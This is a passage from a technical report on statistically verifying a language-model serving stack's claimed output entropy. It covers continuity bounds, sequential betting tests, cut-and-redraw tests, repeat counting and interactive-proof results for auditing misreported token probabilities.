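For *n* possible outputs and a distance of α, a result called the continuity bound limits the difference in entropy:

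|H(p) − H(q)| ≤ α · log₂(n − 1) + h(α)

Here h(α) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability α. *Testing probability distributions underlying aggregated data* uses this bound for its entropy estimates. The quantum version is called Fannes' inequality. Audenaert's *A Sharp Fannes-type Inequality for the von Neumann Entropy* replaced Fannes' original bound with the best possible one.

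*Tight uniform continuity bounds for quantum entropies* (2015) gives a short proof of the classical case. One can draw X from *p* and Y from *q* together so that they differ with probability α. Someone who knows X needs at most h(α) bits on average to learn whether Y is different. If it is, they need at most log₂(n − 1) more bits to learn which of the other outputs it is. The entropy of Y is therefore at most the entropy of X plus the right side of the bound, and the same argument works with X and Y exchanged.

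For language models, *n* is very large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, an output of 600 tokens has log₂ n = 600 × 16.61, or about 9,966 bits. A distance of 0.01 then allows an error of 99.7 + 0.08, or about 100 bits, which is two and a half times the requirement.

An error of this size is possible. Suppose the stack returns output A 99 percent of the time and output B otherwise, which gives 0.08 bits of entropy. The reported distribution gives A the correct probability but spreads the remaining 1 percent evenly over every other possible output. The total variation distance between the reported and true distributions is 0.01. B has a reported surprisal of about 9,972 bits, so it adds 99.7 bits to the expected average surprisal even though it occurs only 1 percent of the time. The reported next-token entropies also add up to about 99.7 bits on average, so the two estimates agree again.

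The average surprisal can be even further off. If *q* gave B a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, B would add 1,000 bits to the average without noticeably changing the total variation distance. The continuity bound limits the difference between the entropies of *p* and *q*, but the verifier's average is a cross-entropy, which total variation distance does not bound.

*Tightening continuity bounds for entropies and bounds on quantum capacities* (2023) improves the bound by also using the local distance, the largest difference in the probability of any single output. This would help little here. If the stack spread its 1 percent evenly over a billion outputs instead of always returning B, no output's probability would be off by more than about one part in 100 billion, but the entropies of *p* and *q* would still differ by more than 99 bits.

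Capping surprisals at 60 bits limits the overstatement. If the distance is 0.01, outputs whose reported probability is less than half the true one make up at most 2 percent of what the stack produces. With the cap, the expected average then exceeds the true entropy by at most 2 × 0.01 × 60 = 1.2 bits. But the verifier would have to know that the distance over whole outputs is that small. Errors at separate positions can add up, so for 600 tokens this could require a distance of about 1 in 60,000 at each position.

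The stack's own assurances can't establish this. In *Verification of Statistical Properties*, Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026) study a verifier that draws samples from a distribution and can question an untrusted party with unlimited computing power. To confirm that a distribution over *k* outcomes is uniform, the verifier still needs on the order of √k samples, a result they credit to Chiesa and Gur. For 2⁴⁰ outcomes, that is about a million samples. An honest party's answers would fit a uniform distribution, and the verifier could work those answers out alone, so asking doesn't reduce the number of samples it needs.

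A prover can convince a verifier that a distribution is far from uniform using only a constant number of samples. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a sample from the distribution or a uniformly random outcome, and the prover guesses which it received. If the two distributions are at a distance of 0.9, the prover can guess correctly 95 percent of the time, and if they are identical it can't do better than chance. The same game can't prove that they are identical, because a prover can guess badly on purpose. An untrusted stack could therefore use the game only to show that its samples don't follow *q*.

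### Bounding the KL divergence

The cross-entropy identity shows what the verifier is missing. In the running example, the 41.3 bits are a lower limit on the cross-entropy, so the entropy satisfies

H(p) ≥ 41.3 − KL(p‖q)

with 95 percent confidence. To certify 40 bits, the verifier needs either an argument that *p* = *q* or proof that the KL divergence is at most 1.3 bits. A guarantee that no output's true probability exceeds its reported one by more than a factor of 1.26 would be enough, because it limits the divergence to log₂ 1.26, or 0.33 bits.

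KL divergence can give a usable limit on the overstatement even when the total variation distance is large. For the 60-token outputs sampled at the wrong temperature, the total variation distance between *p* and *q* is at least 0.87, close to its maximum of 1, but the KL divergence is only 10 bits. A verifier that knew this could subtract 10 bits from its entropy estimate and still certify a model with longer outputs.

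Whole outputs alone can't give the verifier the missing upper limit on KL(p‖q). The verifier can estimate H(p, q) well, so an upper limit on KL(p‖q) would give it a lower limit on H(p). McAllester and Stratos prove that any lower limit on entropy that holds for every distribution and uses only the pattern of repeats among N samples grows no faster than the logarithm of N. For 400 outputs and 95 percent confidence, their theorem implies that the lower limit will be below about 23 bits at least nine times in ten.

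The divergence does, however, split into contributions from individual tokens:

KL(p‖q) = Σₜ E[KL(pₜ‖qₜ)]

Here pₜ and qₜ are the actual and reported distributions of token *t* given the text so far, and the average is over texts drawn from *p*. For a 100-token output, a total of 1.3 bits allows an average of 0.013 bits per token. A single position often has only a few likely tokens, so the verifier can compare their reported probabilities with how often they appear.

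## Testing reported probabilities against sampled tokens

Each output gives the verifier a sequence of tokens sampled from *p* and the reported probabilities *q*. A test can reject *q* if those tokens would be too unlikely under it. The model-change test by Chauvin and colleagues can't do this because it ignores which tokens the stack sampled.

A test's false-alarm rate, α, is the chance that it rejects accurate probabilities. Its power is the chance that it rejects probabilities that are wrong by a stated amount.

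### Counting tokens at one position

The verifier chooses a forced prefix, requests one more token many times and counts the results. Suppose the stack reports a probability of 0.50 for a token that really appears 55 percent of the time. If 0.50 were correct, 850 draws would contain the token 425 times on average, and 450 times or more in just under 5 percent of cases. At a true probability of 0.55, the count reaches 450 about 90 percent of the time. The general formula for the number of draws is

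n = [ (a · √(q(1 − q)) + b · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − q) ]²

where *a* is 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and *b* is 1.282 for a power of 90 percent. This version only looks for a token that appears too often. Testing for errors in both directions raises *a* to 1.96 and the number of draws to about 1,050.

Small errors take many more draws to detect than large ones, because the number required grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the reported and true probabilities. Distinguishing 0.50 from 0.505 takes about 86,000 draws. In the example where tokens are sampled at a temperature of 0.5 but probabilities are reported for a temperature of 1, the most likely token has a reported probability of 0.665 and a true probability of 0.867, and 36 draws are enough. When a format rule forces an opening brace with a reported probability of 1/32, two braces in a row would have a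 probability of only about one in a thousand if the reported value were correct.

Reporting a probability of 0.50 when the true value is 0.55 overstates the entropy by 0.007 bits, or by 0.7 bits if the error occurs at each of 100 positions. The running example can tolerate an overstatement of 0.013 bits per token, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.567 when the reported one is 0.50. To detect an error of that size, the verifier would need about 470 draws at one position, or 47,000 for all 100 positions of a single output. Those draws would not test other outputs, which have different contexts.

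Some published methods use far fewer draws. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates token probabilities from at most 16 draws per prefix, but it only needs the estimates to rank many texts in roughly the right order. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), a paper on AI cheating in exercises, uses counts instead of the reported probabilities when those don't match the frequencies of the returned answers. It uses 30 calls and the Clopper–Pearson method, which gives exact confidence limits for a probability. If an answer appears in 15 of 30 calls, the 95 percent confidence interval for its probability is 0.31 to 0.69.

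### Pooling every token

The 400 outputs already contain tens of thousands of draws, each from a different context. To use them all, the verifier can add up the gap between surprisal and reported entropy over every token:

M = Σₜ [ log₂(1/qₜ(yₜ)) − H(qₜ) ]

If the stack draws each token from qₜ, every difference is zero on average given the text so far. The running total is then a martingale, meaning its expected next value is its current value, as with a gambler's winnings in a series of fair games.

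Tokens are not independent. One unusual word changes the distributions of all the words after it, so formulas for independent draws don't apply. But the martingale property makes the differences uncorrelated, so their variances add. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) uses this to prove that the average surprisal of a long text, under the model that wrote it, is very likely to be close to the average entropy of its token distributions. The paper also defines a log-deviation λ, the standard deviation of the surprisal under one token distribution. Dividing *M* by the square root of the sum of the λ² values gives a number that, over thousands of tokens, is approximately normal with standard deviation 1.

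In the temperature example, λ is 0.94 bits and the average difference is −0.40 bits per token. A test on about 40 tokens would detect this difference 90 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent. The 400 outputs already contain 24,000 tokens, so the verifier needs no extra requests.

Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, use the same differences to decide whether a given model wrote a text. They prove that the rates of false alarms and misses fall exponentially as the text gets longer, and that for some pairs of models no test can do better. They also consider models that return no probabilities, where the tester must estimate each distribution from repeated samples. With 1,000 samples, their test came close to its performance with exact probabilities in most settings, though some settings may need more samples.

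If the stack lists only the 20 most likely tokens, the verifier can treat all the others as a single outcome with the leftover probability. These 21 outcomes cover every possible token, so the differences still average to zero if *q* is accurate.

The pooled test can't detect an error at a position where all reported options are equally likely, as in the stored-list example. It can also miss errors in opposite directions, because they can cancel. For example, if a stack sampled too conservatively in the first half of each output and too freely in the second, the total could stay near zero, although both halves would overstate the entropy.

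Grouping the tokens makes such cancellation less likely. The verifier can keep separate totals for early and late positions, or adapt the standard check on weather forecasts, which tests whether it rains on about 70 percent of the days with a 70 percent forecast. For tokens, the verifier would collect all candidates with a reported probability between, say, 0.6 and 0.7 and calculate what share the sampler picked. In the temperature example, it picked 87 percent of them. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) develops versions of this check that remain valid when results arrive day by day and the tester can stop at any time.

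### Betting against the reported probabilities

Tests that allow stopping at any time usually take the form of a bet. The verifier starts with a wealth of 1 and names a rival distribution *r* for the next token. When the token arrives, the wealth is multiplied by r(y)/q(y), so it grows if the rival gave that token more probability than *q* did. After *n* tokens, it is

W = Πₜ rₜ(yₜ) / qₜ(yₜ)

If the stack draws tokens from *q*, the expected factor is Σ q(y) · r(y)/q(y) = Σ r(y) = 1, so the bet is fair. A theorem from 1939, Ville's inequality, limits how often fair bets make anyone rich:

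P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most one half. At α = 0.01, the verifier rejects *q* as soon as its wealth reaches 100. It can check after every token because the chance of wrongly rejecting *q* is at most 1 percent across all checks combined.

If the tokens really come from *p*, the wealth grows on average by

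KL(p‖q) − KL(p‖r)

bits per token, where one bit is one doubling. The best rival is therefore *p* itself, and the wealth then grows at the rate of the KL divergence, an interpretation that *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) traces to a 1956 report by Kelly. In the temperature example, a rival with the true temperature of 0.5 multiplies the wealth by 1.30 each time the most likely token appears, and by 0.48 or 0.18 when one of the others does. On average, this is a gain of 0.167 bits per token.

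A hundredfold gain is 6.64 doublings, which takes about 40 tokens at an average of 0.167 doublings per token. The exact average is between 40 and 42 tokens because the wealth usually ends slightly above 100. The standard deviation is about 22 tokens, but a single 60-token output will usually be enough. Any test that has the same false-alarm rate and is certain to detect the error eventually needs at least about 40 tokens on average. *Multiscale Sequential Auditing of Quantile Regression with Point Masses* (2026) derives a bound of this kind from Wald's identity, which states that the average final log-wealth is the average gain per token times the average number of tokens.

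The verifier won't usually know the true temperature. A wrong guess slows the test or makes it useless:

| Rival's temperature | Average gain per token | Average tokens until rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.167 bits | 40 |
| 0.7 | 0.121 bits | 55 |
| 0.9 | 0.041 bits | 164 |
| 0.25 | −0.084 bits | usually never rejects |

A bad rival *r* never increases the false-alarm rate, because the bet is fair under *q* for any *r*. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) uses such bets to certify the reliability of AI agents. In its tests, the false-alarm rate stayed below its limit for every bet size tried, but the average time to certification ranged from 14.6 to 403.9 missions across those sizes.

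The remedy described in the same paper is to split the initial wealth between several rivals. With eight rivals, each starts with an eighth, so the right one has to make up 3 bits. In the temperature example, this takes 18 more tokens, bringing the average to at most about 58. The eight could include several temperatures and several truncation settings. The verifier may also adjust a rival during the test, as long as it fixes each bet before seeing the token.

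*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) applies a betting test to providers that charge by the token. A dishonest provider could return the right text but claim the model wrote "Morocco" as three tokens instead of one. For each output, the auditor takes the reported number of tokens, subtracts an estimate of the average number the model would use for that text, and bets that the difference is positive. In simulations with small Llama, Gemma and Ministral models, the audit detected inflated counts within about 70 outputs at α = 0.05.

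The test raised no false alarm in 450 audits of honest providers. Artola Velasco and colleagues suspect that Ville's inequality is conservative, whereas *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls it "quite tight" in practice. The difference may be partly because the audits ended after 100 outputs, while the inequality also covers later false alarms.

Their auditor must know the model's true next-token probabilities, either from open weights or through access that a regulator requires. The entropy verifier doesn't need trusted probabilities to place its bet, because *q* is the claim it is testing.

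### Cutting an output and redrawing the next token

Neither the pooled test nor the temperature rivals can detect a stack that reports uniform probabilities but picks its tokens from a stored list. A uniform distribution is the same at every temperature, so each bet would multiply the wealth by exactly 1. A rival built from the list would increase the wealth, but the verifier doesn't have the list.

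The verifier can avoid this problem by sampling more than once from the same context. It cuts one of its sampled outputs at a random position, fixes the text before the cut as the context, and redraws the next token several times. If the reported probabilities are uniform but the same token keeps coming back, *q* is wrong.

The test has to cut a sampled output at a random position because each token's contribution to the KL divergence is an average over prefixes from *p*. If *q* overstates the entropy by *D* bits over *T* tokens, the divergence at a random cut in a random output therefore averages *D*/*T* bits.

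Suppose outputs are strings of 40 bits, and the stack reports a probability of 1/2 for each bit but samples only from a random list of 2²⁰ strings. It overstates the entropy by 20 bits, or half a bit per position. Near the start of a string, thousands of listed strings share the prefix, and about half of them continue with 0 and half with 1. After about 20 bits, usually only one listed string still matches, so the remaining bits, about half of all positions, are fixed.

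When a bit is fixed, ten redraws at its position will all match the original. If the reported probabilities were accurate, that would happen once in 1,024 attempts. A verifier that tries seven random positions has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one fixed bit, and a false-alarm rate below 0.7 percent. The test takes 70 single-token requests. By comparison, checking the original 400 strings for repeats would find one only about 7 percent of the time. The test assumes that the stack continues a forced prefix the same way it continues its own text.

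A prefix that the verifier made up would be much less useful. Only about 3 percent of random 25-bit prefixes match any string on the list, and for the others the sampler has nothing to continue from. *Tight simulation of a distribution using conditional samples* (Adar, 2025) similarly leaves the result of conditioning on a zero-probability event undefined.

*Improved Bounds for High-Dimensional Equivalence and Product Testing using Subcube Queries* (Adar, Fischer and Levi, 2024) turns cutting and redrawing into a general test of whether two distributions over strings are equal. An average divergence of 0.013 bits could come from a small error at every position or from an error of 1.3 bits at one position in a hundred. Detecting small, widespread errors takes many redraws at a few positions, while detecting large, rare ones takes a few redraws at many positions. The test uses a method by Levin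 that tries a range of these combinations, which requires only a logarithmic factor more sampling than if the right combination were known in advance.

For strings of *n* bits, the test needs on the order of n/ε² requests, up to logarithmic factors, to detect a total variation distance of ε. The previous best was n²/ε². The test compares two distributions that are both available only through samples, so a verifier that can read *q* directly has an easier task. For larger alphabets, *n* is the number of bits needed to write the string, which is 1,661 for 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. With ε = 0.1, the test would need about 166,000 requests before constants and logarithmic factors, and a small total variation distance doesn't limit how much the entropy is overstated.

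It would take even more draws to ignore *q* and estimate each output's probability directly. Adar proves that estimating one string's probability to within a factor of 1 ± ε takes on the order of n²/ε² draws, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For 40 bits and an error of 10 percent, this is about 160,000 draws per output, again ignoring constant factors.

Other tests assume stronger access. *Sampling and Identity-Testing Without Approximate Tensorization of Entropy* (2025) reviews methods that restrict any chosen positions of a string, and *Complexity of High-Dimensional Identity Testing with Coordinate Conditional Sampling* (2022) studies tests that can fix every symbol but one and redraw that one. A serving stack generates text left to right, so it can fix what comes before a token but not what comes after it.

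Betting also works on redraws, where the rival's probabilities can depend on the earlier draws. If the first *k* draws at a position all gave the same bit, the rival can assign that bit a probability of (k + 1)/(k + 2) on the next draw. With the original bit as the first draw, ten matching redraws raise the wealth to 171, which is enough to reject at α = 0.01 without using the stored list.

### Allowing for numerical noise

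An honest stack may sample from scores that differ slightly from the ones it reports. With enough data, any test will detect such differences. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared pairs of providers that served the same model. Its test flagged 14 of 15 pairs because of differences in numerical precision and low-level software.

The verifier can allow a token's true probability to exceed the reported one by a factor of up to 2^η if it divides every betting factor by 2^η. The expected betting factor before the division is at most 2^η, so the adjusted bet is fair or unfavourable. The division reduces growth by η bits per token. In the temperature example, η = 0.05 raises the average number of tokens needed to reject from 40 to about 57, and with η above 0.167 the test would usually never reject.

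The tolerance also reduces the entropy the verifier can certify, because errors of up to η bits per token may pass the test. For 100-token outputs, η = 0.05 would permit an overstatement of 5 bits, but the running example has a margin of only 1.3 bits, so η can be at most 0.013.

Numerical noise can shift individual log-probabilities by more than that, but random shifts need a much smaller tolerance than worst-case shifts. If each log-probability is off by 0.05 bits, equally often in either direction and unpredictably to the verifier, the average betting factor grows by less than 0.001 bits. A tolerance of 0.013 easily covers this, but not a constant shift in one direction, which would overstate the entropy and should lead to rejection.

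Tolerances from other audits may not suit an entropy certificate. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for providers that secretly answer some requests with another model. It scores the returned text under the claimed model and removes any shift that affects the whole batch, such as a change of temperature, because honest providers use different settings. It then tests whether individual responses are still unusual. On 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent. But this procedure would discount a temperature mismatch, even one that adds 10 bits to a 60-token output. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) instead has the auditor set the largest acceptable difference in advance, but that difference is between distributions of behaviour scores and doesn't convert into bits of entropy.

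### Dividing the false-alarm rate between tests

A verifier that runs several tests gives an honest stack several chances to fail. If it runs four tests at 1 percent each, the total false-alarm rate can reach 4 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, it can run each test at 0.25 percent. In a betting test, this raises the threshold from 100 to 400, which takes 2 more bits, or about 12 more tokens in the temperature example. The verifier could also divide the 1 percent unequally, giving more to the test it expects to be most useful.

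Repeating a test over time causes the same problem. Twelve monthly tests, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, would reject an honest stack at least once in 46 percent of years if the results are independent. A single betting test that runs all year keeps its original false-alarm rate.

*Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) compares ways of combining bets that run in parallel. One way is to divide the false-alarm rate α equally among *k* bets, which means raising an alarm when any one bet's wealth reaches *k*/α. The alternatives are to average the wealths or to multiply them.

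Multiplication works well when many of the bets win. Suppose the verifier tests seven cut positions with ten redraws each. Three positions have a fixed bit, and the bets on the other four each lose two thirds of their stake. The product is about 60,000, well above the threshold of 100, while the average is 73. If one position in a hundred has a fixed bit, the 99 losing bets reduce the product to almost zero. Averaging still succeeds in that case if the verifier makes 17 redraws per position instead of ten.

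Bharti and colleagues propose putting half the stake on the average and half on the product. This rejects nearly as fast as the better of the two. In their simulations with 250 data streams, the product failed to reject within 1,000 steps when only a few streams deviated. When three quarters deviated, the product and the half-and-half method typically rejected within 50 steps. The verifier should multiply only bets on separate draws, because several bets on the same tokens could win together by chance. Averaging bets on the same tokens is still valid.

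A low false-alarm rate protects honest providers, but users of the certificate care about the chance that a model with too little entropy passes. The confidence level in Hoeffding's inequality limits that chance to 5 percent if the overstatement is within the amount the verifier subtracts. If the overstatement is larger, the model can pass only when the tests miss the error. The chance is therefore at most the larger of 5 percent and the miss rate, so the verifier needs tests with at least 95 percent power to keep this bound at 5 percent.

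### How much a passed test proves

A test with low power often passes a stack that reports wrong probabilities. If the verifier makes only 100 draws at a position and sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, it will miss a true probability of 0.55 behind a reported 0.50 about three times in four. Passing the test is therefore very weak evidence of accurate reporting until the verifier states which errors the test would have detected, and how often.

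In the running example, the relevant error is an overstatement of more than 1.3 bits. Surprisals are capped at 60 bits per output, so a stack that misreports a fraction *f* of its outputs and is accurate on the rest can raise the expected average by at most 60 × *f* bits. To raise it by 1.3 bits, the stack must misreport at least 2.2 percent of its outputs. At that rate, a random selection of 137 outputs would include at least one misreported output 95 percent of the time, and the full 400 would contain about nine on average. The test must also be able to detect the error in a misreported output once it is selected.

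The number of draws needed depends on how the error is distributed. If 1.3 bits are spread evenly over 100 tokens, a betting test with the perfect rival would need about 510 tokens on average, far fewer than the 40,000 the verifier already has. If the whole error is at one position in every output and the verifier doesn't know which, it needs about 300 random cuts to hit that position with 95 percent probability. Ten redraws at each cut would bring the total to 3,000 requests. A verifier can also concentrate its cuts where the reported surprisal is high on average, because a position can't overstate the entropy by more than its average reported surprisal.

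IRIS, a method by Zhang and colleagues, requests short random strings because each model has its own biases in producing them. Before contacting the provider under suspicion, the auditor collects strings from known models, measures how quickly errors fall as the number of requests grows, and calculates how many requests are needed for the desired statistical power. In tests with commercial models, when a provider sent 30 percent of requests to another model, IRIS detected the substitution with an average power of 85 percent and a false-alarm rate of 1.7 percent. That average covers only pairs of models that were different enough to qualify for the test.

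Power also varies with the type of deception in other audits. *API-TAIL*, with 200 requests, detected a 10 percent substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. *SLICE* (2026) uses two of the IRIS prompts on two models whose most frequent replies barely overlap, so a single reply is strong evidence of which model wrote it. Neither result measures the power to detect a wrong temperature, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude temperature changes from their audit because these changes bring a provider no extra profit.

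An entropy verifier can measure the statistical power of its tests by running an open-weight model on its own machine, making the stack misreport on purpose, and counting how often the tests reject. For example, it could sample at temperature 0.5 and report log-probabilities for temperature 1, truncate the distribution without adjusting the log-probabilities, or draw from a stored list. The tests could still be much less likely to detect kinds of misreporting that the verifier did not simulate.

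## What repeated whole outputs can prove without trusting the report

A verifier that trusts neither the reported probabilities nor the stack's handling of forced prefixes still has the 400 outputs. If it doesn't know in advance which outputs the stack is more likely to produce, the only useful information in them is which ones are identical.

### The repeat test

Four hundred outputs form 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs. If the stack draws evenly from N possible outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/N, and the chance of seeing no repeat is approximately

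P(no repeat) ≈ e^(−79,800/N)

The probability of seeing no repeat is 5 percent when N is about 26,600. A verifier that sees no repeat can therefore conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that a uniform source has at least 26,600 possible outputs, or 14.7 bits of entropy.

Without the assumption of uniformity, the guarantee for min-entropy is much weaker. The worst case is a source with one fairly likely output, where all the others are so rare that they never repeat. If the likely output has probability *m*, the sample contains no repeat as long as that output appears at most once:

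P(no repeat) = (1 − m)⁴⁰⁰ + 400m(1 − m)³⁹⁹

This falls to 5 percent at *m* = 0.0118, so the verifier can claim only 6.4 bits of min-entropy.

The limit falls much less for Shannon entropy. Two outputs match with probability Σ p(y)², which is also the average probability of a sampled output. By Jensen's inequality, this average is at least 2^(−H) for a source with Shannon entropy H, so the sample contains at least 79,800/2^H matching pairs on average. The matches may be concentrated in a few high-probability outputs, which makes a sample with no repeats somewhat more likely. Allowing for this lowers the limit from 14.7 to about 14.4 bits. With correct log-probabilities, the same number of outputs was enough to certify 41.3 bits.

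More outputs raise these limits slowly:

| Outputs, all different | Entropy of a uniform source | Min-entropy of any source |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14.7 bits | 6.4 bits |
| 4,000 | 21.3 bits | 9.7 bits |
| 40,000 | 28.0 bits | 13.0 bits |
| 2.6 million | 40.0 bits | 19.1 bits |

At 100 tokens each, 2.6 million outputs come to 260 million tokens for a single prompt, which a well-funded verifier could afford. But many honest models would fail the test. The collision entropy, −log₂ Σ p(y)², determines how often two outputs match, and it can be far below the Shannon entropy. In the earlier model with 171 two-option tokens, the Shannon entropy is 45 bits. Two draws of the same token match with probability 0.955² + 0.045² = 0.914, so the collision entropy is only 0.13 bits per token, or 22 bits in total. A sample of 2.6 million outputs from this model would contain about 700,000 matching pairs.

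The repeat test is more useful for a specific choice, because the verifier can apply it to any feature of the outputs. Suppose a model makes seven design decisions, each time picking from eight equally likely options, for a total of 21 bits. The combinations in 400 outputs will all be different 96 percent of the time, which lets the verifier claim about 14.4 bits for the combination of decisions. A guarantee of 14.4 bits on choices that matter may be more useful than one of 40 bits on a whole program, because most of those 40 bits could come from variable names.

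The test assumes that the outputs are independent draws. A stack that records what it has already returned could work through a list of 400 answers without repeating any. Spreading the requests over unconnected accounts makes this harder. The test also measures pooled entropy, so a stack could avoid repeats without any randomness by adding a counter to each prompt and having the model derive its answer from the counter.

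### What a single repeat shows

A uniform source with 40 bits of entropy produces a repeat in about one of every 14 million sets of 400 outputs. Repeats are no more likely than this from any source with at least 40 bits of min-entropy, because the chance that two outputs match cannot exceed the probability of the most likely output. A stack that draws from a stored list of 2²⁰ outputs produces a repeat in about 7 percent of such sets. A repeat is therefore about a million times more likely from the list than from a uniform 40-bit source.

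The absence of a repeat is very weak evidence, since the list also produces none 93 percent of the time. The verifier would need about 2,500 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing a repeat.

A repeat is weaker evidence against a Shannon requirement. The model with 171 two-option tokens meets a 40-bit Shannon requirement, yet its most likely output has a probability of 0.00038, and a sample of 400 contains a repeat about 1.6 percent of the time. To tell this model from the stored list, the verifier can treat the reported probabilities as a prediction about repeats. If they are correct, the expected number of matching pairs with a surprisal of at least *s* bits is at most

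79,800 × 2^(−s)

For *s* = 23, this is less than 0.01, so if an output with a reported surprisal of 23 bits or more appears twice, the verifier can reject the reported probabilities with a false-alarm rate below 1 percent. An honest report from the 171-token model would usually pass, because the output most likely to repeat has a surprisal of only 11 bits. The stored list, with its reported 45 bits, would fail at the first repeat.

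However, a repeat hardly changes the entropy bound that the verifier can prove. For a uniform source, one matching pair among the 400 outputs lowers the bound from 14.7 to 14.0 bits.

### Why a better analysis would not help

Suppose someone picks a list of 2²⁰ strings at random from 2⁴⁰ possible ones. As long as no string repeats, 400 draws from the list look exactly like 400 draws from the full set, because every combination of 400 different strings is equally likely in both cases. No statistical method can then tell the two samples apart, however much computing power it uses. For a random list of M strings, repeats become likely only when the number of draws is on the order of √M.

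How many samples an entropy estimate takes depends on the kind of entropy. Adibi and Krysta (2026), in *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation*, compare the costs for a source with *k* possible outputs and a fixed error:

| Quantity | Samples needed, up to a constant | For k = 2⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| Collision entropy | √k | about 1 million |
| Shannon entropy | k / log k | about 40 billion |
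| Min-entropy | k · log k | about 30 trillion |

They prove their lower bound for min-entropy by hiding one slightly more likely output at a random place among *k* equally likely ones. The bound also corrects an earlier paper's claim that k/log k samples were enough. Collision entropy is the easiest to estimate because the verifier only has to count matching pairs. It is never larger than Shannon entropy, so a lower limit on it is also a lower limit on Shannon entropy. Correct log-probabilities would not make it much easier to estimate, since Jafarov's lower bound of √k holds even when the verifier can look up probabilities.

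Limited computing power is a further obstacle. *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (2025) shows that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), no efficient verifier can check whether samples come from a given efficiently samplable distribution once its entropy is high enough. With such a function, a computer can stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from a random one. Low-entropy distributions are easier to check because the verifier can compare the samples with a short list of likely outputs. For a 40-bit requirement, counting repeats in a few million outputs is practical, so this obstacle matters more for larger requirements.

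### Samples labelled by an untrusted prover

A stack that returns log-probabilities gives the verifier a claim about each sample as well as the sample itself. Checking these claims might take less data than estimating the entropy from samples alone. Computer scientists study this question as interactive proofs for distribution properties, in which a verifier draws samples from an unknown distribution and questions a prover that knows the whole distribution but may lie.

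*Verifying The Unseen* (Herman and Rothblum, 2022) showed that a verifier can check a claimed entropy in this way with about √N samples, where N is the number of possible outputs. The exchange takes two messages, and its length also grows as √N. For N = 2⁴⁰, the verifier needs about a million samples, compared with 40 billion to estimate Shannon entropy without help. These figures leave out logarithmic factors and the extra samples needed for greater accuracy.

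Their later protocol, in Herman and Rothblum's *Doubly-Efficient Interactive Proofs for Distribution Properties* (2023), has the prover label each sample with its approximate probability. For each item on a list, the verifier secretly tosses a coin. Depending on the result, it either draws a real sample or picks a decoy uniformly from all N possible outputs. It sends the mixed list to the prover, which returns a probability for every item or declares that the item can't occur. The verifier then makes two checks without further help:

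- **Group size.** If outputs labelled with probability *v* make up a share *w* of the real samples, there should be w/v such outputs in total. The decoys should receive that label in proportion to this number. The prover can't treat decoys differently because it doesn't know which items they are.
- **Collisions.** The verifier draws a fresh sample and counts how often the labelled outputs reappear. An output labelled *v* should reappear in a share *v* of the new draws.

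Suppose a dishonest prover gives the same label to a group of outputs, half with a probability of one in a million and half with four in a million. The collision check depends on the average probability, so only a label of 2.5 in a million passes it. The group-size check depends on the average of 1/p, so only a label of 1.6 in a million passes it. No single label passes both checks unless all the outputs in the group have the same probability.

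The decoys are unnecessary if the verifier only needs a lower bound on entropy. Apart from sampling error, labels that pass the collision check cannot overstate the entropy, because by Jensen's inequality the average surprisal of a group is never below the surprisal of its average probability. In the example, the label that passes has a surprisal of 18.6 bits, which is below the true average of 18.9 bits.

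The 2022 protocol needed an extra check for the opposite error. Herman and Rothblum explain that a distribution can have the same collision probability as a uniform distribution over S outputs without being uniform, and its entropy is then higher than log S. Proving that the entropy isn't higher took an honest prover more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for N = 2⁴⁰. The 2023 version reduced this to roughly N steps.

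The collision check needs no decoys, which would work poorly on a serving stack. The stack generates the real samples itself and could log them, and a decoy made of random tokens would be easy to recognise as text that no model would write. The check does need enough outputs for some to repeat. Among 400 outputs, no repeats are expected at a label of 40 bits, and there are usually none at 20 bits either.

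No protocol that relies on ordinary samples can do substantially better. Chiesa and Gur's lower bound for confirming uniformity, also on the order of √N samples, applies to entropy too. Herman and Rothblum explain that it holds even when the alternative is a distribution that is uniform over half of the N outputs, whose entropy is only one bit lower. Canonne and colleagues show that the bound remains √N with several provers that know the same distribution, so consulting several providers of the same model doesn't help.

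### Properties that take a constant number of samples

The √N bound does not apply to every claim. The coin-tossing game of Canonne and colleagues can show that a distribution is far from uniform. It can also show that two variables depend on each other, or that a distribution is far from every distribution in a class that is easy to learn from samples. In a version with two provers, each prover knows only one of two distributions, and together they convince the verifier that the two are far apart.

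These properties do not include a lower limit on entropy. Each protocol proves that some difference exists, but an entropy certificate must rule out hidden concentration in the distribution. Proving that a distribution belongs to one of the learnable classes still takes √N samples if the class includes the uniform distribution.

Canonne and colleagues prove one negative result about entropy. It concerns turning a question about which of two distributions has more entropy into a question about how far apart two distributions are. The known method for doing this needs the program that generates the samples. A method using only samples would need on the order of 2^(n/2) of them for strings of *n* bits, again about a million for 40 bits. Otherwise, it could be used to prove uniformity with fewer samples than that task requires. They leave open whether samples that come with their correct probabilities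 would be enough for the related theory.

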